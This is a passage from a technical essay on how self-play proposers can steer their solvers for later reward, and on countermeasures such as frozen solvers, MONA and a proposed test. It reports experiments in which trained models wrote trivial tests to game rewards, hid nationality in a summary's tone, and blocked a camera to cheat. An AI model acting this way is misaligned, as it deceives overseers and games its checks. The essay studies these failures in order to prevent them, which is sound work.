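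Suppose a proposer can give up 0.1 now to make the next round's reward 0.3 higher. If there are four distinct proposers and the solvers rotate among them, the one that makes this choice loses 0.1 and another gains 0.3. But if all four are copies of one model, and training adds their rewards over several rounds into a single total, that total rises by 4 × (0.3 − 0.1) = 0.8 per round when they all make the sacrifice. Rotating the solvers changes which copy collects each reward, but it doesn't change the total.

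Copies weaken rotation even when the training code doesn't add up their rewards. A proposer that cares about its copies' rewards, or expects them to reason as it does, has a reason to leave the next copy a solver that can earn it high rewards. Developers who run one proposer in parallel on many solvers should therefore not rely on rotation. Limiting each copy's credit to the current round protects them instead.

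Even with distinct proposers, rotation can fail once the solvers diverge, as Krueger and colleagues' recommender experiment suggests. A shared task buffer would also undermine rotation, which assumes the solvers don't influence one another. Training several solvers also takes a lot of extra compute if the developers only need one.

### Taking the current solver out of the reward

A more thorough approach is to reward the proposer using a solver that never changes. Fan, Ye and Lin (2026), in *DARC*, do this by finishing the proposer's training before the solver's begins. Their proposer reads a document and a target solve rate of 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2, then writes a question. A judge model checks that the question is based on the document. If it isn't, the proposer gets −1. Otherwise,

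proposer's reward = 1 − |D − target|

where D is the solve rate of a fixed base model. With a target of 0.5 and a measured solve rate of 0.375, the reward is 0.875.

Fan and colleagues then freeze the proposer, collect its questions and train the solver on them from easy to hard. The solver sees only the question during this training. To get an answer key, they sample several answers from a copy of the solver that can read the source document, and treat the most common one as correct.

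Nothing the trained solver does can affect the proposer's reward, so the proposer has no incentive to steer the solver, however far ahead the proposer plans. But the design is stricter than the aim requires, because the proposer also gets no credit for the solver's next update and its reward measures only difficulty.

Fan and colleagues' stated reason for this design is instability. They prove a theorem about a toy model in which a solver of ability φ answers a question of difficulty τ correctly with probability

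1 / (1 + e^(τ − φ))

The proposer tries to write questions that the solver has a one-half probability of answering correctly, which means matching the questions' difficulty τ to the solver's ability φ. Between rounds, the solver's ability changes by a fixed amount η. According to the theorem, if the current difficulty lies between the solver's old and new abilities, a small step that improves the proposer's current objective worsens its next one.

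For example, suppose the solver's ability is 0 now and rises to 1 by the next round, and the questions have difficulty 0.3. The questions are slightly too hard for the current solver, which has a success probability of about 0.43. The proposer's update might lower their difficulty to 0.2, which raises the probability to 0.45. But the improved solver would have a success probability of 0.67 on the old questions and 0.69 on the new ones, so the update moves the probability further from one half.

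This theorem concerns stale feedback. The solver improves by η whatever questions it gets, so the proposer in this model cannot steer it. The theorem also covers only one update. The proposer gets fresh feedback in the next round and can adjust, so falling behind the solver doesn't by itself mean that training breaks down. If the solver changes little between rounds, the reversal occurs only in a narrow band of difficulties.

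Fan and colleagues looked for instability in practice by replicating R-Zero and testing the proposer from every iteration against the solver from every iteration. The fourth proposer's questions were easier than the third's for every solver, and the fifth's were harder again, although they had expected the questions to get steadily harder. When the proposer and solver came from matching iterations, accuracy averaged about 0.443 and showed no trend towards one half.

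The changes in difficulty are better evidence than the average, because even a proposer that met R-Zero's target perfectly could produce questions that the solver answers correctly less than half the time. R-Zero aims for half of the solver's answers to match the majority answer, which is sometimes wrong. The changes fit the theorem, but one replication can't rule out ordinary variation between iterations.

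The table shows average scores on nine reasoning benchmarks. SPICE is another self-play method that uses documents.

| Starting model | Before training | R-Zero | Absolute Zero | SPICE | DARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 41.9 | 48.2 | 46.9 | 50.2 | 52.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.9 | 53.7 | 52.8 | 53.9 | 56.3 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 24.6 | 35.2 | 35.5 | 38.4 | 40.6 |

DARC uses documents, which R-Zero and Absolute Zero lack, so SPICE is the fairer comparison. DARC beats SPICE by 2.0 to 2.4 points. Better answer labels may account for some of that lead, because replacing them with ordinary majority votes lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's scores by 1.7 points in mathematics and 0.5 in general reasoning. No experiment switched the proposer's scoring to the changing solver while keeping everything else the same, so the benefit of the fixed solver is unknown.

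Questions from a proposer trained against one fixed solver seem to suit another solver almost as well. When Fan and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter model on questions from the 4-billion-parameter model's proposer, it scored 70.9 in mathematics and 37.5 in general reasoning, compared with 71.1 and 37.8 when it used a proposer trained against its own base model. The result may not extend to longer training, in which the solver could outgrow all three difficulty levels.

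### Weights, memory and selection

Several routes to steering don't pass through the reward formula, so they need measures of their own.

In Zhao and colleagues' system, the proposer and solver share weights, so training the solver directly changes the proposer. R-Zero prevents this by giving each its own weights, which requires training and storing two models. But the two models start as copies of the same base model, so separating them doesn't remove a tendency to seek reward that the base model already had.

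Clearing the proposer's memory between rounds removes the record it could use to infer how its tasks change the solver. But a proposer that sees no earlier problems is more likely to repeat them. A compromise is to show earlier tasks in random order, without their rewards, solve rates or round numbers. The proposer could still imitate them, but it would learn much less about which ones had earned high rewards.

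Developers can't avoid choosing among runs, so selection needs a different kind of rule. They can choose by the solver's accuracy on problems that weren't used to calculate the proposer's reward, and ignore the proposer's total reward. A proposer can't benefit from this selection by keeping the solver weak.

### Paying for a forecast

All of these measures either reward near-term results or stop rewarding the solver's learning. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, describe a third option, in which an overseer predicts how useful an action will be and the agent earns reward for the prediction. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. At each step, the agent learns to maximize

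immediate reward + the overseer's approval

and later rewards never enter the sum. A proposer trained this way could earn reward for a task that should help ten rounds later, provided that the overseer can see why.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that such an agent has no incentive to control any state or reward after the current step, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning gives it an incentive to control all of them. The agent still has an incentive to influence the overseer. For example, a proposer might add a comment praising a task's educational value, so the overseer should see the task without the comment.

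Their experiments compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same rewards for both:

- *Writing tests, then code.* A Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. The first reward covered whether the tests were correct, but not whether they were thorough. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests that almost any code would pass. MONA earned less reward, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests.
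- *Judging loans.* The same kind of model summarized an application without mentioning nationality, then decided from the summary alone. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision perfectly. Ordinary training led the model to hide nationality in the summary's tone. MONA reached about the best score possible without using nationality.
- *Pushing boxes.* An agent in a small grid world had to push one box into a hole, and a camera ended the episode once it saw this happen. Agents with a long horizon learned to block the camera and push in both boxes. The MONA agent pushed in one.

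The first setting is the closest to self-play, because the model's tests determine the reward its code can get, much as a proposer's tasks help determine the solver that will attempt its next tasks. But both language-model settings have only two steps, and neither trains a second model.

Farquhar and colleagues have another result that bears on rollback. In the loan setting, they replaced the overseer's judgement of a summary with the result of having a frozen copy of the model make the decision. The agent again learned to hide nationality in the summary, and the frozen model's decisions depended on the hidden nationality. Although the agent couldn't coordinate with its future self, it could still set up a high-reward second step for the frozen model to take.

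A proposer would face the same incentive if designers scored its tasks by simulating several more rounds with a frozen proposer and adding up that proposer's rewards. Scoring the tasks with a single trial update and a test on reference problems stays within the boundary, because the score doesn't include any later proposer's reward. This is still riskier than a forecast by Farquhar and colleagues' standard, because it can reward effects the overseer wouldn't have understood or approved.

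Farquhar and colleagues also consider a compromise that counts the rewards of the next few steps and relies on approval to account for later effects. This makes the episode boundary less clear. If each round's tasks get credit for the next round's reward, training rewards the proposer for using round 1 to prepare for round 2. What it writes in round 2 depends on training that also credits round 3, so round 3 can indirectly influence round 1. They expect this indirect influence to be milder than the incentives from ordinary long-horizon training, though hard to predict.

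There is little evidence yet about how good the overseer has to be. In the grid world, adding noise to the approval made the fully myopic agent less reliable at the task, although a somewhat longer horizon could offset this without bringing back the cheating. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tried approval from trained classifiers in the same grid world. In the released data from the original experiments, the agent cheated in 91.5% of episodes under ordinary training and in none under MONA with perfect approval. With Heath's best classifier, the agent also never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval.

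That is little reassurance, because an agent that nearly always fails has few chances to cheat. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and ran most setups only once. More training might produce a competent agent or bring back the cheating.

MONA also doesn't address gaming within a step. An overseer might notice padded theorems or renamed copies, but optimizing only for the current round doesn't discourage them. The Guide in Self-Guided Self-Play is a partial example of such an overseer, since it scores theorems without observing the effects of training on them.

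### What a short horizon costs

In *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) measured how much it hurts training to judge decisions by their near-term results. They studied programs that tune a network's learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Repeating a full training run for every adjustment would take too much compute, so these programs usually judge a setting by the loss a short time later.

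A tuner that optimizes the loss only one step ahead sets learning rates far too small. In some directions the loss changes steeply, so noisy training steps bounce the parameters around. Smaller steps reduce this bouncing and lower the loss immediately. In other directions the loss falls gently, and only large steps make much progress. Because the tuner favors the immediate reduction, it chooses small steps that barely move the parameters in the gentle directions.

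On an artificial problem with 1,000 parameters and 250 training steps, a schedule that minimized the loss one step ahead ended at a loss of 63.86. The best constant setting ended at 42.19, and a schedule that minimized the final loss ended at 4.25. Wu and colleagues compared schedules tuned over 100 steps and over 20,000 steps in a small network that learned to recognize handwritten digits. After 20,000 steps, the training loss was more than a thousand times as high with the 100-step schedule as with the 20,000-step one.

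The bias requires both noise and a mixture of steep and gentle directions. When either was missing, looking a single step ahead was optimal on the artificial problem. Training a neural network normally involves both. SOAR judges a dataset after ten student updates, well short of the 100-step horizon that did badly here. A proposer chooses tasks instead of step sizes, so these numbers don't carry over, but the mechanism might. If it does, tasks that steady a skill the solver half knows could earn a higher reward than tasks that slowly build a new one.

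Suppose lesson L doesn't raise the solver's accuracy, but lesson M adds 20 points once the solver has learned L. Reviewing old material adds 1 point per round. Over ten rounds, a proposer that only assigns review gains 10 points, while one that assigns L, then M, then eight rounds of review gains 28. Training on one-round episodes still makes the proposer assign L less often, because L earns a reward of 0 and review earns 1.

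Designers can recover some of this loss by making each round larger. If one dataset contains both lessons and the student learns L first, the proposer earns the 20 points in that round. SOAR's datasets of 64 problems are large enough for this. The proposer can then plan within a dataset, which also gives it more opportunity to game the reward. An overseer who knows that M depends on L could reward L directly, without enlarging the round.

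Leaving the proposer untrained would avoid almost all of these incentive problems, and R-Zero's results suggest how much performance that would sacrifice. On mathematics benchmarks, Qwen3-4B scored 42.57 before self-play, 45.01 after training on questions from an untrained proposer, and 49.93 with a trained proposer. Training the proposer therefore accounted for about two thirds of the gain. For Qwen3-8B, the corresponding scores were 48.64, 52.10 and 53.72, so training the proposer accounted for about a third.

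How much learning the solver loses to a boundary also depends on which reward the boundary cuts off. Under a difficulty reward, later rewards mostly reflect what the solver has failed to learn, so it loses little when training ignores them. Under a signed progress reward, a proposer that looked ahead would often teach better, so a strict boundary sacrifices some learning. Its main benefit in that case is protection against long plans to exploit flaws in the reference problems.

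### A proposed test

No published experiment compares these measures on a language-model proposer. The following design would compare them by planting a family of tasks that lower the proposer's present reward and raise its later rewards. It adapts Krueger and colleagues' game in which an agent plays against its own last move, but here the later benefit comes through the solver's parameters.

In each round, the proposer writes four small datasets and chooses one of two templates for each. The ordinary template earns a fixed base reward of 0.5, and the "key" template earns 0.4. Key datasets also teach the solver an arbitrary fact, such as the colour of an invented object. At the start of the next round, the reward code tests the solver on this fact several times and adds a bonus to every dataset's reward in proportion to the share of answers that match what was taught. The experimenter scales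 the bonus so that each key dataset adds 0.075 to each of the next four rewards. Before the solver trains on the new datasets, a few counterexamples erase the fact, so the bonus lasts for one round.

A key dataset therefore lowers the current reward by 0.1 and raises later rewards by a total of 4 × 0.075 = 0.3. Always picking the ordinary template earns the proposer an average of 0.5 per dataset, compared with 0.7 for always picking the key template. One-round training should still teach the proposer to avoid the key template. In a positive control, each dataset also gets credit for all four rewards in the next round, which makes the key template worth 0.2 more than the ordinary one.

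Each protective measure needs a setup that is likely to fail without it, because adding the measure to a setup that already avoids the key template wouldn't be informative. The last column gives predictions.

| Setup likely to fail | Measure to add | Predicted effect on key choices |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the best-paid half of datasets, pooled across proposers and rounds | Take the best half within each proposer's round | Fewer |
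| Credit for two rounds | Freeze the solver during both | Fewer, since the solver never learns the fact |
| Credit for two rounds | Roll back every solver update | Fewer |
| Credit for two rounds | Put the question about the object to a fixed copy of the solver | Fewer |
| Selection among distinct proposers on 20 rounds of reward | Rotate the proposers among more than 20 solvers | Fewer |
| Credit for two rounds, summed over copies of one proposer | Rotate the copies | Little change |
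| Credit for one round, with a log of past choices and rewards in the prompt | Clear the log | Fewer, if the log had any effect |
| Credit for one round, with one model in both roles | Use separate models | Unclear |
| Approval from an overseer who knows about the bonus and predicts total reward | Ask the overseer only whether the task teaches programming | Fewer |

The experiment would mainly compare the share of key datasets in the last 50 rounds with and without each measure. Every setup also needs runs in which the bonus is zero, since a proposer might favor one template only because it is easier to write. Swapping the two templates' topics between runs would also help with this. The prompt should start the proposer near an even split, so that it tries both templates often enough to learn from them. If the positive control doesn't learn to choose the key template, a low share elsewhere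 could just mean that the proposer hasn't had enough training.

The compute required would be manageable. A 200-step *CompassPlay* run with a 7-billion-parameter model took about 95 GPU-hours. At that rate, eight setups with five runs each would need about 3,800 GPU-hours, though selection and rotation would need more because they train many models at once. A much smaller model could probably handle a choice between two templates.

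A second version should give a reward of 0.5 for both templates and keep the bonus. One-round training would then favor neither template, so it would no longer correct a proposer that chose the key template to increase later reward. If key choices stayed rare in the first version but rose above the zero-bonus runs in the second, the 0.1 penalty had been keeping them rare, and later reward could still influence the proposer's choices despite the measure under test.
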